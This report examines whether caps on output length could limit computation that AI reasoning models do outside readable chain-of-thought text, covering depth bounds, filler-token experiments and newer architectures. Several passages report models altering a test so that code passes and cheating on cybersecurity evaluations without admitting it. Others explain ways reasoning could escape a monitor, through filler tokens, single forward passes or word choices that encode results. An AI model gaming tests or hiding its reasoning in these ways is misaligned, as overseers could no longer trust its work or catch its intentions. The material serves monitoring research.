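# Output length budgets as a limit on unmonitored computation in reasoning models

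## What a length budget is supposed to limit

An output length budget is any limit or penalty on the amount of text a language model writes. It can be a hard cap on the length of a reply, a setting for how much effort the model should use, or a training reward that falls as outputs grow longer. Developers use them mainly to save time and money. Budgets might also serve a safety purpose, because some of the computation behind a model's answer does not appear in its text, and limiting the text reduces the total computation.

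Language models read and write in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. To produce one token, the model runs its entire network once, from the first layer to the last, in what is called a forward pass. It then adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text to produce the next one. A reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 forward passes. Each pass consists of operations on large arrays of numbers, and a person can read only the token it produces.

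The chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer or action. Users of earlier models had to ask for it. Reasoning models write it at length by default because their developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Usually the reward depends on the final answer and nobody grades the CoT. As Korbak, Balesni and colleagues pointed out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), the CoT may therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intent to misbehave.

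*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by the think tank IAPS, describes a case of this kind. Researchers asked a model to make some code work. The model wrote in its CoT that it would "fudge" a test, then altered the test so that the existing code would pass. A reviewer who looked only at the test results would have seen a success and missed the plan to cheat that was written in the CoT.

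CoT monitoring permanently assigns a person, or more often another model, to read the CoT for signs of misbehavior. This monitor can then block an action or pass it on for closer review. A system's monitorability is how well a monitor can tell what matters about the model's behavior from the material the monitor can see.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

A monitor of this kind is useful only if the reasoning that matters appears in the CoT. Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons to expect that it often will. The first is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. The second and stronger reason is necessity, meaning that on hard enough tasks a model can't reach the answer without writing down intermediate results.

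The necessity argument depends on how information moves through a transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. Information moves only up the stack, and each layer can also use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens. If the network reaches a result in its top layers, the bottom layers of the next forward pass can't access it except through the token, which comes out at the top and goes back in at the bottom.

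A single forward pass can perform only a limited number of successive steps. Some calculations need thousands, each using the result of the one before, such as doubling a number, subtracting seven, squaring the result, and so on. To go past the limit, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it in a later pass, so the chain of thought serves as its working memory. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this limit into an exact measure, the longest run of successive steps a model can take without passing through readable text.

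The bottleneck limits depth, the number of steps that can follow one another when each uses the result of the last, but not width, the amount of computation that can run in parallel. A transformer has a great deal of width, so it can look up a hundred unrelated facts without writing anything in between. It does have to write intermediate steps to follow a chain of a hundred facts in which each fact determines which one to look up next.

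Korbak and colleagues concluded from this that transformers must use the CoT as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that humans can understand the CoT by default. They call this the externalized reasoning property. The first claim follows from the architecture, but the second is an observation about current models, which learned to write from human text and mostly still use words as people do. Nothing in the architecture prevents a model from giving its tokens meanings that humans wouldn't recognize.

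The property ensures that some of the reasoning appears in the text, but not necessarily the incriminating part. A model could write out the harmless part of a hard task and reason through the harmful part outside the text.

Some harmful acts also need very little reasoning. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five tried to cheat, often without mentioning it in their CoT. Looking up an answer online or probing the test software takes no elaborate plan. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, accepts in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that CoT monitoring will miss such harms.

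The argument also assumes a standard transformer. A network that feeds its internal state back into its own lower layers could take many more steps in a row without writing anything. Whether any leading model already does this is disputed. *Caution*, an opinion column in Mint, repeated a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, uses a technique of this kind called "recurrent depth". *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat*, from the Romanian outlet Digi24, says that OpenAI contests the reporting but acknowledges that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, which the company says it did not intend.

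### Where work can go unread

Hidden computation here means computation that affects the answer or action but that nobody can read from the written text. In an ordinary transformer, it can happen in three places: inside a single forward pass, across filler tokens, and across ordinary text that appears to be about something else.

A single forward pass performs billions of operations and produces one token. With a vocabulary of around 100,000 entries, that token can carry at most about 17 bits of information, so it leaves out almost all of the computation in the pass. Most of what it leaves out is routine and harmless, but a consideration that influences the answer can also arise and disappear within one pass.

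Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, explain how a model could need its chain of thought (CoT) to solve a hard problem and still leave one of the reasons for its answer out of it. Suppose a model has to diagnose a patient and must first convert the laboratory values into familiar units. It needs the CoT for the conversion, but it can then weigh the patient's age in one forward pass without writing anything about it.

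Bürger and colleagues tested for such omissions by comparing how often a model gave a particular diagnosis when an attribute was present in the patient's file and when it was absent. They included only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a CoT, which rules out the possibility that the CoT was merely added to an answer the model already had. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses in these cases, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The CoTs almost never mentioned either influence. This shows that a CoT can omit factors behind the answer even when the problem is hard and the CoT is long. The method cannot show in which pass an influence entered, so it does not prove that the unmentioned computation happened in a single pass.

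Filler tokens are tokens that carry no information about the problem, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 100 before the answer. The model still performs a round of computation for each one. It can use these rounds to work on the question and draw on the internal results when it answers, while a monitor reading the text sees only the filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that filler raises the accuracy of many leading models on synthetic tasks, whereas *Think Fast* (2026) found practically no effect across its own set of benchmarks.

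A model could also do hidden computation while writing ordinary text, where it would be harder to notice than in a row of dots. The pass that produces the word "therefore" in a paragraph about tax law could in principle also advance some other calculation. Unlike a fixed row of dots, prose could also carry intermediate results back to the model's first layer, because the model can often choose between several equally suitable words and its choice could encode a result.

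For now, this is more a possibility than an established behavior. Baherwani and colleagues tried to train an open model, Qwen3-235B, to use its written reasoning about one question to help with a second. Their results were largely negative because the model found easier ways to get the reward.

Models seem to be doing a growing share of their work without writing it down, which makes the question pressing in late 2026. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, AISI, 2 December 2026) reports tests of leading models before release and finds that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about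 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only 6-minute problems.

### The proposal

If every forward pass does far more than its token reveals, then each token a model writes gives it another chance to do hidden work. Nobody can yet inspect the computation in each pass, but anyone who runs a model can cap the number of tokens, which limits the number of passes and so the room for hidden work. A model with a cap of 500 tokens gets about 500 forward passes to compose its reply, and a cap of 50,000 gives it a hundred times as many.

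A length budget is attractive because it can limit hidden reasoning without detecting it, which a monitor cannot do. It restricts filler, coded prose and methods that no researcher has thought of yet equally, and it requires no understanding of the network's internals. A model also cannot get around a plain token count by rewording its text, because the count does not depend on what the tokens mean.

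How much a cap achieves depends on its slack, the tokens a budget allows beyond those the visible task needs. If a budget allows *B* tokens and the visible task needs *V*, then

slack = *B* − *V*.

Suppose a physics problem takes 400 tokens of written working and the cap is 2,000. That leaves 1,600 tokens of slack, enough for 1,600 forward passes that the visible task does not require. Lowering the cap to 500 removes 1,500 of those passes and still leaves room for all the written working. At a cap of 300, the model must either drop some of the working or fail the problem.

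*V* is hard to determine. It varies by problem, so a uniform cap that is barely enough for a hard problem leaves a lot of slack on an easy one. It also varies by model, since a more capable model can skip steps that a weaker one has to write down. Estimating *V* from how much the model normally writes counts any padding as part of the need.

The proposal has two versions, which differ in what they count. One caps total output, counting every token equally. This cap is simple to enforce and hard to dispute, but if set too low, it cuts some of the reasoning the monitor is meant to read.

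A penalty on padding is more selective than a plain cap. Padding is any output the visible task does not need, whether filler tokens or superfluous prose, and the penalty aims to reduce the slack while leaving *V* alone. The model may still write 10,000 tokens on a problem that needs 10,000 tokens of working. However, a person or another model must judge which tokens the task needed. Dots and counting are easy to spot, but a paragraph that double-checks an earlier step may be padding, prudent reasoning, or cover for something else, and its wording may not settle which. The penalty therefore brings back some of the dependence on detection that the plain cap was attractive for avoiding.

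The effect of a length budget also depends on whether it applies during use or during training. A cap during use cuts the text off without changing the model. A length penalty during training changes the model, and Korbak and colleagues named it as an example of a training objective that might cause a model to skip important reasoning steps in its CoT.

There are two main objections to length budgets. A budget cuts visible reasoning along with the room for hidden work, and *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer CoTs are typically easier to monitor. A budget also doesn't limit work that needs no extra tokens, because the model can do that work in the forward passes that even the shortest answer requires.

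## What a token cap restricts inside a transformer

A token cap limits how many forward passes a transformer can run. Because of the routes information can take through the network, this removes much of the width available for hidden computation but very little of the depth.

### How results move between layers and positions

A transformer's computation can be pictured as a grid in which each token of the prompt and the reply has its own column, called a position. Every column has the same number of layers, which is 62 in Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. A token enters at the bottom of its column as a long list of numbers, and each layer changes that list in two steps. First, attention compares the position with earlier ones and mixes in what the layer below computed there. Then a feedforward network transforms the result at that position alone.

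In a 62-layer transformer, layer 41 at position 501 can use what layer 40 computed at position 500, but at position 501, layer 40 and the layers below it can't. Information moves up one layer at a time, either staying at the same position or moving to a later one. Every path therefore reaches the top after 62 layers, however long the text is.

A row of filler dots gives a transformer more positions to compute at, but no more layers at each position. The forum post *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* compares filler to making the layers larger, and chain of thought to adding more layers. Twenty dots could each check a twentieth of a long list, and the last position could combine their results in a higher layer. But every dot enters at the first layer with no new information except its position, so it can't begin where the previous dot finished.

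A result from a later layer can return to the first layer only through a token that the model chooses. For example, to answer when Barack Obama's wife was born, the model needs her name before it can look up the date. Unless it writes the name out, the layers that supply the name must come before the layers that supply the date. If they come after, no number of filler dots will help, but writing "Michelle" will, because it makes the name available to the earlier layers.

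Extra token positions can sometimes make up for a lack of sequential depth. A calculation with three single-digit intermediate results has 1,000 possible combinations of those results. A model with 1,000 spare positions could in principle assign one combination to each, check them all at once, and keep the one in which every step follows from the one before. With five intermediate digits, the same method needs 100,000 positions. A token cap limits this substitution, though cleverer methods need fewer positions.

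### Measuring hidden depth

Counting layers gives only a rough idea of depth, because designers have no agreed definition of a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count elementary operations instead. They treat the network as a circuit of additions, multiplications and similar operations that take at most two numbers each. The depth of a circuit is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output. Many circuits can compute the same function *f*, so they take the shallowest:

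depth(*f*) = the minimum, over circuits *C* that compute *f*, of the longest path in *C*.

They exclude circuits above a certain size, because a giant lookup table of every possible answer would otherwise make any function look shallow.

Opaque serial depth is the greatest serial depth between one point in the computation that people can read and the next. In an ordinary language model, those points are the tokens, so a transformer's opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass over the longest text the model handles.

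Text length affects this measure because attention adds up contributions from many positions. If each operation can add only two numbers, the quickest way is to add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. Doubling the number of positions requires one more round. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 10 rounds, and adding 131,072 takes 17.

For Gemma 3 27B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out by hand that

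opaque serial depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*,

where *T* is the number of tokens in the prompt and the output together. Only 10 of the 62 layers look back over the whole text. Each of them sums over all *T* positions twice, once to scale the attention weights and once to combine what it has read, which accounts for the 20. The other 52 layers look back over a fixed window of recent tokens.

| Tokens in the text (*T*) | Pairs of positions a full-range layer can compare | Bound on opaque serial depth |
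|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 8.6 billion | 11,662 |
| 16,384 | 134 million | 11,602 |
| 1,024 | 525,000 | 11,522 |

Cutting the text from 131,072 tokens to 1,024 reduces the number of positions 128-fold but lowers the depth bound by only 140 steps, or about 1.2%. An output cap lowers the bound even less when the prompt is long. After a 100,000-token prompt, cutting the output from 31,072 tokens to 1,024 lowers the bound by fewer than 8 steps.

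These figures are upper bounds, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues found a circuit of that depth but a shallower one may exist. The numbers also depend on what counts as one step. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at the safety organisation Redwood Research count any operation on two numbers as a single step and merge operations where they can. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), they bounded the smaller Gemma 3 1B at 1,954, compared with 4,490 in the earlier paper.

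A large depth figure also doesn't necessarily indicate much reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues attribute about 12,200 steps of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth to a repeated scaling procedure that handles just 16 numbers at a time. They consider this a flaw in their measure because such a procedure couldn't support dangerous thinking.

Their formula for a standard transformer is

depth ≈ *L* (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17),

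where *L* is the number of layers, *d* the length of the list of numbers at each position, *S* the length of the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. It assumes that every layer looks back over the whole text, which makes length matter more than it does in Gemma. With Gemma 3 27B's 62 layers and lists of 5,376 numbers, the formula gives 5,332 at 131,072 tokens and 4,898 at 1,024. That is a fall of 8%, which is still small beside a 128-fold cut in positions.

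Both measures assume that tokens are readable. If a model used its choice of words as a code, its tokens would no longer break up the hidden computation. The depth of that computation would then build up from one pass to the next, so a token cap would limit depth as well.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to the user to judge what is readable. Sheffield and colleagues wanted a number that a developer could calculate before training, so they count tokens as readable if the model first learned them from human-understandable material, the developer adds no new kinds of output, and nobody alters the model to treat tokens as some other type of data. Tokens that meet these conditions still count as readable after ordinary reinforcement learning, "even with aggressive length penalties".

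By design, this measure does not capture how a length penalty changes the text. It would stay the same if the penalty garbled the chain of thought. It would also stay the same if the penalty taught the model to fold several written steps into a single forward pass, because the pass would be no deeper. The measure gives an upper limit on hidden depth, and a model trained under a length penalty could learn to use more of the depth that limit allows. Sheffield and colleagues recommend using the measure alongside direct tests of monitorability and no-CoT capability.

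### What extra positions can buy

Theorists have worked out what a transformer gains from padding by comparing transformers with classes of circuits. The most important class is TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth, however long the input, and a number of components that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Each component can take any number of inputs, and some output whichever value most of their inputs have. Multiplying two long numbers is in TC⁰, but deciding whether a route connects two points in a network almost certainly isn't.

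*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that transformers of fixed depth can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰ if they are given a number of blank tokens that grows as some power of the input length *n*.

Researchers already knew that padding could not take a transformer beyond TC⁰. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) explains that a circuit of fixed depth can simulate a transformer, with a size polynomial in the length of the text. If padding lengthens the text polynomially, the circuit's size is still polynomial in the original length, and its depth stays the same.

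Merrill and Sabharwal showed that padding is also enough to solve every problem in the class. They write a problem as a logical formula whose *k* variables range over the *n* positions of the input, and assign a blank token to each of the *nᵏ* ways of filling in the variables. Each successive layer then evaluates another part of the formula for all of these cases at once, using attention to count how many make that part true.

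The proof assumes that attention uses only the best-matching positions and averages them if they tie, whereas real models spread their attention more smoothly. It also assumes a slightly modified rescaling of the numbers between layers, and numerical precision that grows logarithmically with text length. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) showed that the result still holds with smooth attention if the designer may adjust how sharply attention focuses for each input length. Precision matters more, because with a fixed number of bits per number, padded transformers reach only AC⁰, a smaller class of circuits without majority gates.

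London and Kanade (2025) proved in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that a transformer does worse without padding in one setting, which none of the results above shows. When precision is fixed and the list of numbers at each position grows with the logarithm of the input length, pause tokens (their name for filler) let the transformer solve some problems that it otherwise can't.

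Their proof lets the designer choose new weights for every input length. If a single simple procedure must generate the weights for all lengths, they can prove a gap only between models of the same depth, and only if the number of pause tokens can grow faster than any power of the input length. They could not prove a gap at the higher precision that TC⁰ requires, because the limits of TC⁰ circuits are a long-standing open problem.

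The firmest conclusion about a token cap is that limiting filler removes no long serial calculations outside TC⁰, because filler can't give an ordinary transformer the ability to do them. A cap can still remove parallel work. The theorems describe how abilities grow with input length, so a developer can't use them to work out how much a particular model could do with 500 spare tokens. They also describe what a transformer could compute with some choice of weights, whether or not training would ever find those weights. Pfau and colleagues got a small model to use filler only by training it on specially constructed examples.

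### A search that a cap can shrink

Some tasks need more parallel work than the question's positions allow. Attention compares positions in pairs, so a text of *n* positions allows on the order of *n*² comparisons in each layer, as Svete and colleagues point out. A task that needs *n*³ comparisons may require extra positions.

Pfau and colleagues studied a task of this kind called 3SUM, which asks whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The question has three nested variables, because it asks whether there is a first item, a second and a third that together satisfy the condition. In general, they argue, a transformer can search over *k* nested variables with *nᵏ* filler positions, one for each way of filling in the variables. For a list of 20 items and three variables, that comes to

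20³ = 8,000 positions.

A cap of 1,000 tokens provides an eighth of that, so the same method can search a list of only 10 items, since 10³ = 1,000. With a cap of 50,000, it can search 36. Lowering the cap 50-fold therefore shortens the longest searchable list by a factor of only 3.6, and the factor would be smaller with more nested variables.

The figure of 8,000 illustrates how a cap can restrict hidden work. It doesn't prove that a model with 1,000 tokens would fail, because *nᵏ* positions are sufficient for the search but nobody has shown that they are necessary. The count includes every ordering and repetition of the same items, and a list of 20 contains only 1,140 different sets of three. In Pfau and colleagues' method, each filler token adds one pair, and the next layer searches the list for a third item that completes the sum. Twenty items make only 190 pairs, so this method fits easily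 under the cap.

A single position can also run several comparisons at once. Pfau and colleagues cite a calculation that a small transformer would be able to solve 3SUM for lists of up to 10,000 items, though they consider that estimate unrealistically generous.

An output cap also doesn't limit the computation a model does while reading its prompt. According to a comment on *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning*, a model that reads a list of capital cities has probably looked up all their countries before it is asked which country the second one is in. An AI agent that opens a long file likewise gains thousands of token positions for computation without writing them. Positions before the question are less useful than filler after it, because each position can only use the text up to that point and so can't use the question.

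### How other architectures change the answer

In a recurrent network, an older design, each layer passes an internal state from one token to the next. Information can then move along the text without climbing a layer, and every token adds to the longest route. Leaving out constant factors, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give these formulas, in which *D* is the length of the list of numbers at each position:

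transformer: *L* (log *T* + log *D*)

recurrent network: (*L* + *T*) log *D*

For a recurrent network with 62 layers, cutting *T* from 131,072 to 1,024 lowers the depth, *L* + *T*, from 131,134 to 1,086, a factor of about 121. A cap on such a network therefore restricts long serial reasoning as well as parallel work.

Some newer designs look recurrent but respond to a cap more like transformers. Mamba and DeltaNet layers usually run by updating a stored state, but Sheffield and colleagues explain that a parallel calculation can produce the same result with only a moderate increase in depth. A cap therefore reduces their depth much less sharply than it does in other recurrent models. Padding may still help such models more than it helps ordinary transformers. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) shows that a padded model combining attention with recurrent layers can solve every problem in NC¹, a class that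 theorists think is larger than TC⁰.

A looped transformer runs some or all of its layers several times before it writes the next token. Repeating all the layers *k* times multiplies the depth by *k* without adding a token, so an output cap doesn't limit the added depth. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), depth that grows only with the logarithm of the text length is enough to decide whether two points in a graph are connected, which fixed-depth transformers can't do if standard conjectures hold.

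A looped model might also meet a tight budget more easily. Commenting on reports that GPT-6 Astra uses loops, Sebastian Raschka noted that looping doesn't by itself suppress the chain of thought, but that a model with more internal passes may need fewer written reasoning tokens. A larger ordinary model could also need fewer. Short output is therefore weak evidence that a model is doing little hidden computation.

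OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that a 32-layer model looped twice is inherently no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once.

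In one version of looping, an early loop at one token can read what a late loop computed at the token before, so depth would again grow in proportion to the length of the text. The model could then carry a long serial calculation forward even while writing only a row of dots, and a token cap would cut that calculation short.

Latent-reasoning models replace some written tokens with internal states. Meta's COCONUT, for example, feeds the network's final hidden state back in as its next input. A thousand such steps would make the hidden computation a thousand times as deep as one forward pass. A limit on written tokens would not restrict any of this computation, so the budget would have to count the internal steps too. If a model passes an internal state along with each written token, as the "full-bandwidth transformer" does, a cap on tokens also limits the number of internal states passed.

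Diffusion models need a different count because they fill in a whole block of tokens at once and then revise it repeatedly. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated a depth bound of 608,016 for Google's DiffusionGemma with its maximum of 48 revisions per block, compared with 21,235 for the corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B.

The 28.6-fold gap shrinks to 1.1-fold if the states between revisions count as readable. Engels and colleagues found some support for counting them. When they restricted the information passed between revisions to the eight most likely tokens at each position, the model did as well as before on capability benchmarks, but some of those tokens were hard to interpret. The model usually makes only 12 to 16 revisions, so its depth in practice is about a third of the maximum. Capping the output limits how many blocks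 the model writes, but reducing the depth within each block would require a limit on revisions.

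## What models compute with no reasoning text and with filler tokens

The tightest output budget leaves room only for the answer. The problems a model can still solve under that budget make up its no-CoT capability (what it can do without writing a chain of thought), and no token cap can limit the hidden computation behind those answers. A budget can only remove the capability that extra tokens add, so its usefulness depends on the size of that gain.

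### The floor that no budget reaches

To measure no-CoT capability, testers turn off a model's reasoning mode, tell it to answer immediately, and discard any reply that contains reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues did this with 13 leading models. One task was arithmetic with five to seven nested operations on numbers between −99 and 99. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 99.8% of these problems correctly, compared with 45.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 11% for the open model Qwen3-235B.

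The models ranked differently when they had to multiply two four-digit numbers. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3% on that task but only 18.9% on the nested arithmetic. Accuracy also drops sharply as problems get larger. Without reasoning, most models get more than 90% of three-digit multiplications right, but Baherwani and colleagues report that the leading models cannot do five-digit ones.

Such scores also depend on the set-up. When Baherwani and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own machines, it got 90.6% of the multiplications right, about 9 points lower than through a commercial service. Without ten solved examples in the prompt, it got none right. A low score may therefore only mean that the testers haven't found a prompt that works.

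AISI measures a model's mathematical ability without a chain of thought as a time horizon, which is the time a person would need for the problems the model can solve. *astra is hard to monitor* gives AISI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra at its release as about 30 minutes, and estimates that Astra's general ability alone would have put it between 5 and 9 minutes. Press coverage of AISI's December study gave 40 minutes. AISI warned that its first estimate may be too high, because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI doesn't offer Astra's no-reasoning mode to the public, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

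OpenAI looked into the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), which according to Inc. Russia covers its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Two things raised no-CoT capability: lower perplexity in the base model, and some changes of architecture. The base model is the network as it stands after learning to predict text, before reinforcement learning turns it into a reasoning model. Perplexity measures how poorly it predicts. OpenAI tracks the logarithm, averaged over *N* tokens of text that the model has not seen in training:

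log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens).

With natural logarithms, a score of 0.91 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 40% on a typical step (the geometric mean), and a score of 0.76 means about 47%. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the models in which OpenAI says transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that the score barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then dropped sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

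A likely reason for the link is that base models are trained to predict text without a chain of thought. Textbooks and papers often give a result without the working, and the base model has to predict that result in one forward pass. A model that predicts such passages better has probably learned to do more computation in each pass.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence that the two quantities correlate strongly, and called on all the leading developers to publish both. Correlation alone can't settle the matter, because nearly everything about these models improves from one generation to the next. The timing does fit, though. AISI's time horizon jumped in the same period in which OpenAI's perplexity began to fall again.

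A change in architecture can also let a model compute more without writing more text. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes a recent OpenAI design that lets a model compute for longer before each token, which is consistent with the reports of looping in Astra. When OpenAI released Astra, it attributed the model's lower monitorability to greater general ability and thought that recurrent depth had done little to reduce monitorability so far. OpenAI's November study, which is more general, includes some architectural changes among the causes of lower monitorability.

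Pachocki treats no-CoT capability as an imperfect proxy for monitorability. It is imperfect because a model that can work without reasoning text may still write its reasoning out. OpenAI nevertheless expects models to become harder to monitor through their CoT as they become more intelligent.

Each new model can do more computation without reasoning text, however tightly the developer limits output length. It also needs less written working for a given task, so a fixed token cap leaves more tokens to spare.

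### From no gain to a measurable one

Early experiments suggested that ordinary models can't use filler. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the chain of thought with a row of periods and saw no improvement over answering directly. Pfau and colleagues got a gain in 2024, but only after special training. Sachin Goyal and colleagues had by then added pause tokens during a model's pretraining and improved its scores on a range of benchmarks. Adding the tokens only during fine-tuning gave mixed results.

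Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported contrary evidence in December 2025 in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance*. Claude Opus 4.5, which had received no special training with filler, solved 45% of a set of competition mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately and 51% when filler came before the answer. The gain grew smoothly with the amount of filler. Repeating the problem several times helped in much the same way as filler such as counting.

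That last result complicates a penalty on padding, because restating a problem is an ordinary way to begin solving it, and no one would penalize a model for doing so once or twice.

Greenblatt also tested questions that chain several facts together. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites his finding that 300 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 34% on chains of three facts. Filler lets a transformer do more computation in parallel but doesn't add layers, so the model must already have had enough layers for three lookups in a row. The extra positions presumably gave it more chances to do each lookup correctly.

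### Thirteen models, with and without filler

Baherwani and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. Their prompt began with ten solved examples, each with a question, filler and the correct answer. The filler was a count from 1 to 100, which takes about 200 tokens. After the examples came the real question, the same filler and the word "Answer:", and the model then had to write a number. The control prompt was identical except that it had no filler. Every model got the same 1,000 problems per task.

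In most cases the testers wrote the filler and the word "Answer:" themselves at the start of the model's reply. This is called prefilling, and it prevents the model from reasoning in words before it answers. The companies behind three of the 13 models don't allow prefilling, and an asterisk marks those models in this selection of results.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
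|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
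| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |

Chance can easily produce a difference of two or three points on 1,000 problems, so several of these rows show no real effect. The gains of about 10 points for Opus 4.5 on both tasks, and for Gemini 3 Flash on arithmetic, are well beyond that. Some of the open models gained on multiplication, but none gained clearly on arithmetic, where most of them rarely found the answer even before filler was added. Filler seems to help most with problems that a model can almost solve without it.

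Opus 4.6's apparent 30-point gain on arithmetic is the largest number in the table and the least trustworthy. When Baherwani and colleagues asked the model to write the filler itself, it wrote out real reasoning in about 90% of its replies, which they discarded. The remaining 10% probably contained the easier problems, since the model has less need to write out reasoning for those, and accuracy on easy problems is higher anyway.

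The researchers could measure the size of this selection effect in Opus 4.5, which allows prefilling. When the model wrote its own filler, it reasoned in 61% of its replies and scored 67.4% on the rest. When the start of the answer was prefilled, it almost never reasoned, and its score fell to 57.0%. This 10.4-point difference is about as large as the whole filler effect. GPT-5.5's score of 99.8% may be inflated in the same way. It is also so close to the maximum that the test could not show a gain from filler on arithmetic.

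Further trials with Opus 4.5 used the repeated word "pause" as filler. Placing it after the question raised accuracy by 8.9 points on multiplication and 6.7 on arithmetic. Placing it before the question had no clear effect, with changes of +1.6 and −1.6 points respectively. We would expect this difference if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question. Opus 4.5 gained slightly more when it wrote the pauses itself.

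The effect of filler depends on its content, not only on the number of forward passes it adds. Baherwani and colleagues compared 17 kinds, including Fibonacci numbers, names of animals, US states and dots. Nearly all helped Opus 4.5. In Qwen3-235B, the kinds that lowered accuracy most when the prompt had no solved examples raised it most when solved examples were included. Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication fell from 90.6% to zero when the filler was a list of animals, because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote at great length. Filler can therefore change how a model behaves as well as how much it computes, and a change in accuracy alone doesn't show which has happened.

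These differences may help explain why *Think Fast* found practically no effect across its benchmarks. A gain that depends on the model, task, filler and examples is easy to miss, and averaging over many tasks would dilute it.

### A side task in the filler

The safety question is whether a model could use filler tokens to pursue another aim while it does its visible task. Baherwani and colleagues ran a simple test of this. They used a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's question, to tell the model to multiply two four-digit numbers but write "N/A" whenever the product *x* met a secret condition. The model had to check whether the product met the condition before writing it, and no token showed it doing so.

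| Secret condition | Opus 4.5, no filler | Opus 4.5, filler | Qwen3-235B, no filler | Qwen3-235B, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* is odd | 33.5% | 44.5% | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| *x* leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 | 8.7% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| 4*x* leaves remainder 5 when divided by 7 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Each percentage shows how often the model correctly wrote "N/A" when the condition was met. With filler, Opus 4.5 noticed odd products 11 percentage points more often, and it multiplied as accurately as without it on the remaining problems. It did not improve significantly on the harder conditions.

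Qwen3-235B's result was much higher, at 98.8%, but its accuracy on the products that were not odd fell from 69.4% to 52.1%. Baherwani and colleagues think that it learned a shortcut that hurt its performance on the main task, so they count only Opus 4.5's result as a case of pursuing a hidden aim without doing worse on the visible work.

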